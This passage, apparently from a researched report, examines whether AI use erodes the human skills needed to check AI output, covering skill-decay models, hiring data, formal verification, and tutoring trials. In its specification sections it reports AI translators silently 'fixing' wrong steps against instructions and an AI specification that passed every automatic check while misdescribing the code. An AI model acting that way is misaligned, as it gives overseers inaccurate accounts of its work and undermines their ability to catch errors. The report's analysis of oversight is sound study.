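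Schoolwork also resembles the skills pilots lost more than the ones they kept. Solving an equation or following an argument means keeping track of several steps and noticing when one doesn't fit, much like navigating without a flight computer. According to Casner and colleagues, the 1971 study suggested that people have to practise skills like these often, however well they first learned them. So a pupil who learned algebra well could still be rusty by the time she had to check an AI system's calculations at work.

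But a skill that has faded is easier to deal with than one that was never learned. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time, and the Norwegian results suggest that doctors may need only a period without AI to search as well as before. None of the studies of pilots or doctors measured how quickly people recover, so this is partly a guess. Someone who never learned the material can learn it at 25, but she will need far longer than a refresher course, and her employer first has to discover that she needs it. Hospitals and airlines can discover this because they test people before trusting them with patients or passengers, but a company that hires someone to check AI-written reports may not test her at all.

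The studies could also understate the future risk. Nearly all the experienced doctors and pilots who now work well alongside automation learned their jobs without it, as Bainbridge's plant operators had. Their performance shows how AI affects people with that background, and the first large groups who lack that background are still at school or in training.

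## Models and data on the future supply of skilled checkers

Many of the people who will be able to check AI output in the 2040s are still at school, so nobody can count them. Economists have instead modelled how employers and workers decide whether to keep up a skill that a machine has made less necessary. Their models show how a shortage could arise even if every employer planned sensibly, but cannot predict its size. Employment figures give some evidence of how many young people are starting the careers that produce experienced checkers.

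### Skill that drains away and takes time to rebuild

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation could be a software firm whose reviewers rely on an analysis service to flag faulty changes. Gan and Gan define "verification capacity" as the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker.

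The model treats this capacity as a stock that must be replenished. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period, and any practice or training starts to take effect only in the next period. Managers can preserve skill by leaving some routine work to people, which is slow, or by paying for training. They also bear the cost of every uncaught error. They choose whatever costs least in the long run, given that the checker will be unavailable a fifth of the time.

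Managers' choice depends on how many more errors extra skill would catch. Gan and Gan assume that the staff and the checker each supply evidence about whether something is wrong, and that this evidence adds up (they measure it as the square of d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory). Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already a lot of it. On their numbers, a weak checker and staff with no special training together catch 47% of errors, and well-practised staff raise that to 87%. With a strong checker, untrained staff already bring the total to 99.1% and well-practised staff would raise it only to 99.9%, so managers would be paying for a great deal of practice to catch less than one more error in a hundred.

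They therefore give up most of it, as the table shows. All the figures assume that staff wrongly reject 5% of correct work.

| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

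Without the checker, people with no training for the task would catch about 13% of errors, so staff who catch 21.5% have kept very little of their skill. Managers start rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails and close most of the gap within ten periods, but many errors get through before then.

The managers in this example are not careless, because over the long run the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. The first organisation does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the second misses 23.0%. Organisations that can pass the harm on to others keep even less skill. An organisation that has a medium checker and bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

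Gan and Gan chose illustrative numbers rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. Even the direction depends on the checker being a substitute for skill. Some tools are more useful to experts than to novices, and improving such a tool could give managers more reason to train people.

The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. An AI checker might keep running while missing a whole class of errors, in which case nobody would start retraining. Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker regularly on new cases to reveal such failures.

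### How much skill to hold in reserve

A manager might plan to retrain staff only once the checker fails. Gan and Gan show what this would require with a separate example, in which staff lose 10% of their skill per period and new training first counts four periods after the failure. If the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout and has exactly 1 when the checker fails, it will have only 0.729 three periods later. To still have 1 at that point, it must have 1/0.9³ = 1.372 on the day of the failure, or 37% more than it needs.

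The required reserve grows quickly as training takes longer. With nine periods of decay instead of three, the organisation would have to start with 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.6, times what it needs. Gan and Gan do not model schooling, but it probably affects training time, because relearning a subject is quicker than learning it for the first time. An employer with many staff who never learned the basics at school would need a larger reserve or would face a longer period of poor checking.

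An organisation can also get through an interruption by postponing decisions, using a second checker, hiring outside experts or telling staff to reject work on weaker suspicion. If the staff who worked with the strong checker wrongly rejected 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they would catch 50.6% of errors when that checker first failed. Outside experts are a weaker safeguard if many organisations use the same checker, because those organisations would all need them at once.

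### Which workers get the practice

AI now writes about three-quarters of new code at Google, which then goes to engineers for approval, according to *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). The paper models a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. If the firm gives a worker more of the task, it gets less done today, but she is better prepared to take over when the AI fails.

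A more reliable AI makes a worker's skill harder to preserve because she gets fewer chances to work alone. With the rates of learning and forgetting in Singh and colleagues' numerical example, she has to stay involved in about 55% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails half of the time, and in about 92% if it fails one time in twenty. But a firm with a more reliable AI has less reason to involve her, because it will seldom need her to take over.

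Singh and colleagues distinguish how often the AI works from how good its output is when it works. In their basic model, better output alone does not make the firm neglect human skill, because that skill only matters when the AI fails. This assumption fits a remote specialist who helps a driverless car only when it gets stuck. Gan and Gan reach a different conclusion because the staff in their model also catch errors while the AI is working, as a radiologist might when reading every scan alongside a tool.

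The firm must also decide which workers get the practice. If workers cannot leave, it gives the most to the least skilled, who cost the least to train to a useful standard. If workers can move between firms, a job that builds skill also attracts recruits, and this matters most for workers just below the AI's level. Firms may then give the most practice to their strongest workers. That would hurt people who left school with weaker skills, because they would start further below the AI and might get less chance to catch up.

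### Who pays to train beginners

In many professions, beginners do dull work for less than it is worth in exchange for training. A junior lawyer, for example, does paperwork while the firm's partners teach her the trade. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens to this exchange when AI can do the dull work.

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI has two opposing effects in the model. It makes a beginner's simple work nearly worthless, so she has little to offer in exchange for training. But it also makes a fully trained lawyer more productive, so the beginner has more to learn and the firm can earn more from her later. Which effect is larger depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces with AI to what the AI produces alone. If this ratio is above about 2.72 (the mathematical constant e), training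 is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. For example, if an AI alone did work worth $100,000 a year, a trained lawyer using it would have to produce work worth more than about $272,000. Below the 2.72 threshold, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could eliminate it.

Jobs that consist mainly of checking may not reach this ratio. If an AI tool reads 980 of 1,000 scans correctly, a perfect checker can correct only the other 20, raising the number of correct readings by about 2%. The checker's training pays for itself only if those 20 errors are very costly and the employer bears enough of that cost. A missed brain haemorrhage might meet both conditions, but a mistake in a routine office report probably would not.

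Rayo suggests that universities could prepare students to start work at a level where they add more than AI does alone. He recommends teaching general principles, which he says also help people judge the quality of AI output. Schools and universities would then have to teach more than they do now, while students who have AI do their work may be learning less.

### Knowledge that people share

A checker also relies on what other people have learned. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI could reduce this shared knowledge. When a programmer tracks down a rare bug, she fixes her own program and may post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers. The post mostly benefits others, so she has little reason to consider its value when deciding how hard to work on the problem. If an AI agent gives her the fix, she saves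 the effort, but nobody posts the solution.

Shared knowledge also goes out of date, so people have to keep adding to it. In the model, people gain less from learning when there is less shared knowledge, so they learn less and have even less to share. If AI advice is accurate enough and people respond by learning much less, this cycle can continue until no useful shared knowledge is left. AI can leave people better off if it is moderately accurate, but worse off in the long run if it is very accurate. A code reviewer with an excellent education could therefore still find her job harder, because fewer people would have recorded how programs go wrong.

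*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for depending on how sharply people cut their learning when AI improves, which nobody has measured, and for assuming that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do relax that assumption in an extension, where some knowledge survives even in the worst case. The complete collapse is best taken as a warning about what could happen under certain conditions, not as a forecast.

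MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, says that shared knowledge is safer in professions with mandatory training, where AI erodes but does not eliminate it. Mandatory schooling should also offer some protection, but students can attend every lesson and still have a chatbot do their homework. In the Chinese county, important entrance exams did not stop AI users from falling behind.

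### Why average scores do not settle the supply

None of these models shows how many people will be good enough to check AI output. Average test scores don't either, because many oversight jobs need people who are well above average. The bell-curve example in the first section assumed that everyone loses the same amount of skill. If some students lose more than others, the number who are still good enough can be very different.

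Suppose, for illustration, that skill follows a bell curve and that overseers need a fixed level of skill that 2% of a cohort now reach. The table shows how that share would change if average skill fell by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the loss in the Turkish maths experiment. It also shows the change in the share qualified for a less demanding job, which is now half of the cohort.

| Change in the cohort | Share above the high bar | Share above the lower bar |
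|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 50% |
| Average falls by 0.2, same spread | 1.2% | 42% |
| Average falls by 0.2, spread grows by 10% | 2.0% | 43% |
| Average falls by 0.2, spread shrinks by 10% | 0.6% | 41% |

The same fall in the average could leave the number of people above the high bar unchanged or cut it by more than two-thirds, depending on whether the strongest students keep their skills while others fall further behind. For the less demanding job, the spread hardly matters because the fall in the average causes nearly all of the drop in qualified people. A country could therefore have as many outstanding specialists as before but fewer caseworkers and recruiters who can tell when an AI system is wrong.

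Evidence points to both a wider and a narrower spread. In China, the strongest students lost more than the weakest in monthly exams, which would narrow it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Autor and colleagues that suggests a wider spread. Patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months and then did a task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did either well or badly, which an average score alone would not show.

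### AI and the best young programmers

Yao's own study covers people near the top of a field, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Some also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Competitors have to qualify for these finals, which are supervised and held without AI.

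Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for habits that AI use would probably produce. A programmer who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these habits into a single score.

Among users who had not reached either contest, those with a high score improved less after ChatGPT came out. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, against an average gain of about 300. Among those who had reached the finals, there was no clear link. At the ICPC, programmers who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived did slightly better if their habits had shifted more towards the AI pattern. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, against an average of 4.8.

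Yao thinks the same habits can come from two different uses of AI. Some people let it replace their practice, while others practise hard and use it to learn more. Qualifying rounds without AI would tend to keep out the first group, so the finalists would mostly be from the second. This would also explain why a school's strongest students might benefit from a tool that harms their classmates. This pattern resembles the finding that college students who were already good at checking AI output learned most from a chatbot.

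The evidence for this explanation is thin. The ICPC result for newer programmers comes from only 67 people. Finalists were more likely than other users to drop out of the Codeforces analysis because they had stopped practising regularly, and when Yao relaxed the activity requirement, finalists with a high score also improved less. The habits may not reflect AI use. When Yao compared people at the same stage of their careers, the habits were just as common among programmers who started shortly before the AI tools appeared. Newer programmers also stood out most on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first answer.

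The study also cannot show whether the supply of excellent programmers is growing or shrinking. Codeforces ratings measure people against one another, so they would not change if everyone got worse by the same amount. The finals fill their places every year, regardless of how many people deserve one. To measure supply, researchers would need to give successive cohorts the same problems to solve without AI and count how many people reached a fixed standard.

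### Fewer first jobs

Even well-taught graduates need jobs where they can gain experience. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The most exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others.

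Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. This is roughly what one would expect if beginners' simple work no longer covered the cost of training them, but it does not prove that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on youth hiring in the United States and Britain.

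French data also show a fall in hiring but suggest a smaller effect on employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, so the number of young people in these jobs may have fallen by less than hiring did. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ clearly from others in total employment.

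The American study counts young people in work, while the French one mainly counts new hires, so the sizes of their results can't be compared directly. Together, they suggest that a decline in first jobs is fairly likely in some occupations exposed to AI, but they don't show how much of it is due to AI.

Students may choose other subjects if entry-level computing jobs are scarce. A smaller intake in computing would not necessarily mean fewer good code reviewers, because the students who stayed away might be the least interested, and some might still learn to program while studying mathematics or engineering. But if strong students avoided computing because they saw no jobs, the supply of skilled reviewers would shrink even if AI had not harmed anyone's schooling.

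Demand for checkers also matters, because it can grow faster than the number of experienced people. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the organisers began requiring reciprocal reviewing, but the number of area chairs, who settle disagreements between reviewers and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%. The average number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

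Employers may be slow to notice a shortage of experienced checkers. A 23-year-old whom nobody hires in 2026 would not have become a senior reviewer until well into the 2030s, and until then firms can rely on people who trained before chatbots existed. If firms start hiring beginners again only when those people retire, they will wait years for experienced replacements.

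## Whether oversight will still depend on human skill

Weaker skills among today's pupils could lead to a shortage of skilled human checkers, but that would do little harm if machines could do the checking. AI systems now find faults that experts overlooked for years, and they may come to check one another's work better than people can.

A competent checker can make a good tool's results worse. The scan-reading tool in the first section gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong, and its reviewer catches 15 of those errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct readings. If the hospital always followed her verdict, it would end up with 54 wrong readings instead of 20, because she would miss 5 errors and overrule 49 correct readings. To break even, she could wrongly reject only about 1.5% of correct readings. If the tool made only 2 errors in 1,000 scans, that limit would fall to about 0.15%, so an overseer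 has to be more accurate to improve on a better tool. Her review may still be worthwhile, because a missed bleed does more harm than a false alarm and the hospital can take a second look before acting on her objection. But Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors and biases.

Machines also have practical advantages as overseers, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that automated oversight tools will turn out better or cheaper than people.

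Some evidence from computer security supports them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that an Anthropic model flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, but that figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed. By late May 2026, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, which the company blames on a shortage of reviewers. The model was finding flaws faster than people could confirm them, so the pace of the work still depended on human skill.

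### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for relying on machines is strongest in formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a program. Someone writes a precise statement, for example that the program will never crash on any input below a certain size. A person or an AI then proves it in a language the computer can read. A small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Unlike ordinary tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input the statement describes.

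Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs that code is correct, because a proof checker will reject any nonsense and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and rely on a model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the tested parts of the libraries will finish without a crash or memory error.

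The software verification proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't have to read it all to rely on the proofs. The same is true of the proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a computer-checked proof of a famous theorem about whole numbers. Claude wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Mathematicians needed months to check Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. To rely on the new one, a mathematician mainly has to confirm that it proves Fermat's one-line statement.

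People still have to judge whether the proved statement is the one they wanted. This was fairly easy for the 123 libraries, because nearly everyone wants software not to crash. OpenNET reports that the team converted the statements automatically from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see if it fails. But a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A drug-dose calculator that adds where it should multiply could still be proved not to crash. To rule out that mistake, someone has to write down what the correct dose is.

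### Proving the wrong statement

Such a statement, or specification, is easy to get wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a highest value. A faithful version states that there is a point at least as high as every other point. Swapping the order produces the statement that for every point there is one at least as high. This is always true, because each point is as high as itself, and it leaves open whether a highest point exists. The proof language Lean accepts both versions, and both have valid proofs, so a person has to notice the difference.

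AI translators can also remove an error before it reaches the checker. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system translating the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) into formal language. The system specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

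This example comes from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of eight AI translators on 12,784 reasoning steps and deliberately altered versions of them. All four translators trained specially for the job often corrected wrong steps silently, while general-purpose models did this much less often. *LeanSide* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that translates students' written proofs. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In some of these cases, a student's slip left two matrices impossible to multiply, and the system fixed it despite instructions to keep the student's meaning.

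Tolmach and Klaus also cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of a database program called Etcd. Claude essentially reproduced the description in a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. Its answer passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification services, so they stand to gain if people think specifications are hard to get right, but the figures come from other people's research.

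AI may also get good at specifying what software should do. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, reports an evaluation in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of problems, though a stricter automatic comparison accepted only 81.3%. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using AI to find code that breaks unwritten rules about how a program should behave, and the simplest worked best. If AI can work out what programmers meant, they will have to spell out less. However, AI can only infer an intention that somebody already has. A hospital, for example, still has to decide whether its software should block an unusually high dose or only warn the nurse.

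People also have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker that a proof relies on. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that a mistake in any of these can undermine everything built on it. Researchers have found bugs even in well-known verified systems that experts reviewed for years. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes tested a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct, and found a flaw in the Lean software it ran on. Keles also doubts that anyone can define correctness for things like a user interface, where much depends on taste.

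Writing specifications takes different skills from checking proofs line by line. It is more like setting up a word problem, because the writer has to turn a situation into an exact statement and think of the exceptions.

### Judging research proposals

Much of what overseers judge cannot be stated precisely enough to prove. A research manager choosing between two projects, for example, cannot use a proof checker to decide. Sometimes the results show which project was better. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But many ideas cannot be scored on such tests.

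Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI models on this harder kind of judgement. They had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Each AI model then had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of the remaining 92 pairs.

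The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while random guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range that chance could produce, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, so the test is a poor way to rank models. It also measures agreement with expert researchers, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions, and the 77% figure applies to pairs selected for clear preferences.

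Both the people and Fable 5 may have had too little opportunity to think. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions.

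For now, the result favours human judgement on this task. But the people who did better than the AI were experienced researchers, and nothing suggests that an average school leaver would do so too. The finding is a stronger reason to maintain the supply of experts than to have a person check every AI decision.

### Whether working with AI wears down overseers

The people with the best judgment today may not keep it if they work with AI all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an AI agent has to approve step after step while the agent produces plans, messages and code faster than she can read them, and after a while she starts approving without paying attention. Even experienced programmers come to trust that an agent will do what its plan says, or assume that code is correct because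 it passed its tests. They also get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they see.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train AI models partly on human approval, so careless approvals could make later models worse while overseers become less able to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, which reviews other people's studies and adds no new data. It is convincing about lapses of attention, which researchers have observed in many settings. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings of essay writers, which are too weak to add much, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced doctors may search just as well as before once they stop using AI. Changing a tired overseer's work schedule might help more than retraining her.

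Their description of the job can also support the opposite conclusion, because if an agent produces more than any person can read, there is reason to have another machine read it. Mitchell and colleagues would prefer developers to redesign agents so people can follow them, with deliberate pauses at important points. That would protect human judgement but give up some of the speed that makes agents useful, so companies may resist it.

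Automating AI research could bring the same problem into the laboratories that build AI. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. Companies with automated researchers might employ fewer people who could check the work. The remaining researchers would run fewer experiments themselves and could lose the detailed knowledge of a system needed to find its errors. The results might also be harder to understand.

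Better AI can still leave reviewers with more errors to find, because it can also produce more work to check. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes to its code each week and 2% are faulty. With AI it makes 10,000, and 0.5% are faulty. Each change is a quarter as likely to be faulty, but there are now 50 faulty changes to find each week instead of 20, and the same reviewers have a tenth of the time for each change.

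Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the gap might shrink. AI could free researchers from routine work, leaving them more time for oversight, and could make fewer mistakes than they do. Almost all of this is reasoning about what could happen. Chan and colleagues say there is little data on the effects of automating research, including how often human reviewers miss AI errors. They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and look back at how well their reviews worked, which would have to happen before anyone could say whether the gap is growing.

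### Where weaker skills would cost most

Worse schooling would do almost no harm to the checking of proof steps, because a proof checker does this better than any mathematician. Being unable to follow a line of Lean therefore doesn't make someone a worse overseer. Checking some medical or office tasks may also stop depending on human skill once long records show that human corrections make results worse, though European law may still require a human overseer.

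Weaker skills would do more harm where people write specifications. These people no longer need to do the task quickly or accurately, but they need to know it well enough to recognise a correct result and imagine how things could go wrong. Wayne (2026), who teaches a language for writing such specifications, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that people have to come up with a property before they can verify it. Someone who relied on a chatbot at school to set up every problem would be poorly prepared to do this.

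The loss would be greatest for decisions that can't be checked against an exact specification or a result that soon proves them right or wrong. Choosing which safety research to pursue is one example. Another is judging whether an AI system treats job applicants fairly, which depends partly on values that people have to settle among themselves. The evidence that people make such decisions better than AI is limited, and AI may catch up. But people who depend on AI to form their opinions can't provide an independent check on it.

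### Deciding when people can stop checking

Before a hospital stops having doctors check its scan-reading tool, it needs to know how often the tool is wrong. Doctors can find this out only if they can read scans themselves. The hospital could use a second AI instead, but it would then have the same problem of finding out how often the second AI is wrong.

Declining human skill makes this worse because it can make the tool look better. If the tool gets 20 scans in 1,000 wrong, doctors who catch 80% of the errors will record 16. If their skill declines until they catch only half, they will record 10. The tool's apparent error rate would fall by more than a third without any improvement in the tool, and the hospital might conclude that it no longer needs the doctors.

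One response is to use several AI checkers that work differently, such as ones from different companies with different training data. If their mistakes are unrelated, a few imperfect checkers can catch nearly all errors. But if they learned from similar material, they may miss the same errors. The table shows both cases for checkers that each miss 10% of errors.

| Number of AI checkers | Errors missed if their mistakes are unrelated | Errors missed if all share a blind spot covering 5% of errors |
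|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the checkers share a blind spot, adding a third catches almost no more errors. Because they would all miss the same errors, their agreement would also give false reassurance.

Another reply is to test AI against outcomes. Surgery or a later scan may show whether a patient had a bleed, and anyone can see a program crash. The hospital can also give the checker cases with known answers. A checker that catches 300 out of 300 known errors probably misses no more than about 1% of errors of that kind. A proof checker can also test an AI's work without relying on an AI's judgement, and it is small enough for experts to inspect.

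Outcome tests work less well when results take years to appear or nobody ever sees them. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the applicants its AI rejected would have done. Planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI makes, and someone has to notice if they do.

These methods can therefore reduce the circularity but not remove it. They could also require fewer people, since one team could test a tool for hundreds of hospitals and doctors would not have to check each scan. The team would have to know the subject well enough to choose the right tests and to suspect a blind spot that several AI systems share, which is harder than checking a single scan.

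## Trials of teaching and practice meant to keep checking skills

People who test AI systems, or judge decisions that no proof checker can settle, will need skills that heavy AI use may erode. Researchers have tried to protect those skills by redesigning AI tutors, showing people how much they rely on a chatbot, and teaching students to expect errors. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power require people to practise. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts stopped many of their pupils from using generative AI in school.

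### A maths tutor that withholds the answer

The guided tutor in Turkey avoided most of the harm that an answer-giving chatbot caused, but students learned no more from it than from a textbook. They may have had little reason to work through its hints. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tutor helps students more when they must solve several problems in a row before moving on.

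In March 2026, 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent a class period on a maths platform called NUMI. They all had videos, practice problems and instant feedback, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor that never stated the final answer. After a wrong answer, pupils without the tutor saw a worked solution, while the tutor named the likely misconception and went through the solution in small steps, with a question at each one. If pupils asked the tutor for help getting started, it offered them a choice between the right first step and a plausible wrong one.

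The platform also randomly assigned about half of the pupils to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could go on. It gave each pupil one of two topics to practise. A week later, 6,327 of them sat a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other.

The mastery rule made pupils do much more work. Without AI, it raised the number of problems they completed in the first exercise from about 5 to 10 and the share who got three right in a row from 30% to 58%. But it did not improve their results a week later.

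| What pupils had | Correct answers on the practised topic | Correct answers on the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI tutor nor mastery rule | 39% | 34% |
| Mastery rule only | 37% | 32% |
| AI tutor only | 37% | 32% |
| Both | 39% | 33% |

In every group, practising a topic improved results by about five or six percentage points. Pupils with both the tutor and the rule did about as well as pupils with neither, so a school that already had the basic platform would have gained nothing measurable by adding both.

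Oreopoulos and colleagues put more weight on a narrower comparison among pupils under the mastery rule. On the test question that matched the first exercise they had practised, 40.2% of pupils with AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without. The gap is about 0.07 standard deviations, and the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 6.5 percentage points. On the matching question from the topic they had not practised, the scores were nearly identical, at 34.1% and 33.9%. The researchers chose the first exercise because nearly everyone reached it, while the tutor slowed pupils down and left fewer of them time for the second. Their reason is fair, but the result is still only suggestive.

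The gain also appeared only on topics the researchers classed as more difficult, where pupils with AI scored 50% and pupils without it scored 44%. It is hard to know what this split means, because pupils without AI scored only 30% on the other topics, even though these were classed as easier.

The tutor's clearest effect came straight after a mistake. Under the mastery rule, pupils without AI got their next attempt right 32% of the time, and pupils with AI about 40%. Pupils with AI also needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, though they took nearly three minutes longer. Working out why an answer is wrong is good practice for an overseer. But the platform had already marked their answers wrong, so these pupils never had to notice the mistakes themselves, and they did not have to find faults in anyone's work on the test a week later.

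### Showing people how they use a chatbot

Another approach lets the chatbot give answers but tells people how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 British adults practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Four of the five groups had a chatbot that offered guidance by default and gave the complete answer only on request.

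After each problem, two of these groups read a short comment on how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. The comment did not tell them to ask for less help. One of these two groups and a third group earned points based on how much help they had sought: 10 for a correct answer without AI or with guidance only, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

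| Group | Problems on which people asked for the whole answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot and comments | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot, comments and points | 10% | 64% |

The comments roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for the whole answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. Both results were barely significant, and only because Maier and colleagues had planned to test for an effect in one direction. By the more usual two-sided standard, the improvement on the test could be due to chance.

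The points did not help. People in the points group used the chatbot less, but they also made fewer useful requests for guidance, and their test scores were the lowest of any group. The comments seem to have worked more selectively. People who read them were about as likely as the chatbot-only group to ask for a complete answer at least once, but less likely to ask for one again on the next problem.

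People who read the comments did about as well as people who had never had AI, so at best the comments prevented a loss. There may have been no loss to prevent, because the gap between 62% and 65% could easily be due to chance. Having to ask explicitly for the answer may have deterred many people, since fewer than 40% of the chatbot-only group ever asked. In Liu and colleagues' similar experiment with fractions, most AI users mainly asked for answers.

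Participants also rated their confidence in each test answer, so the researchers could check how well people told their right answers from their wrong ones. People did more of the work themselves, but the comments made no detectable difference to this ability.

### Teaching students to expect errors

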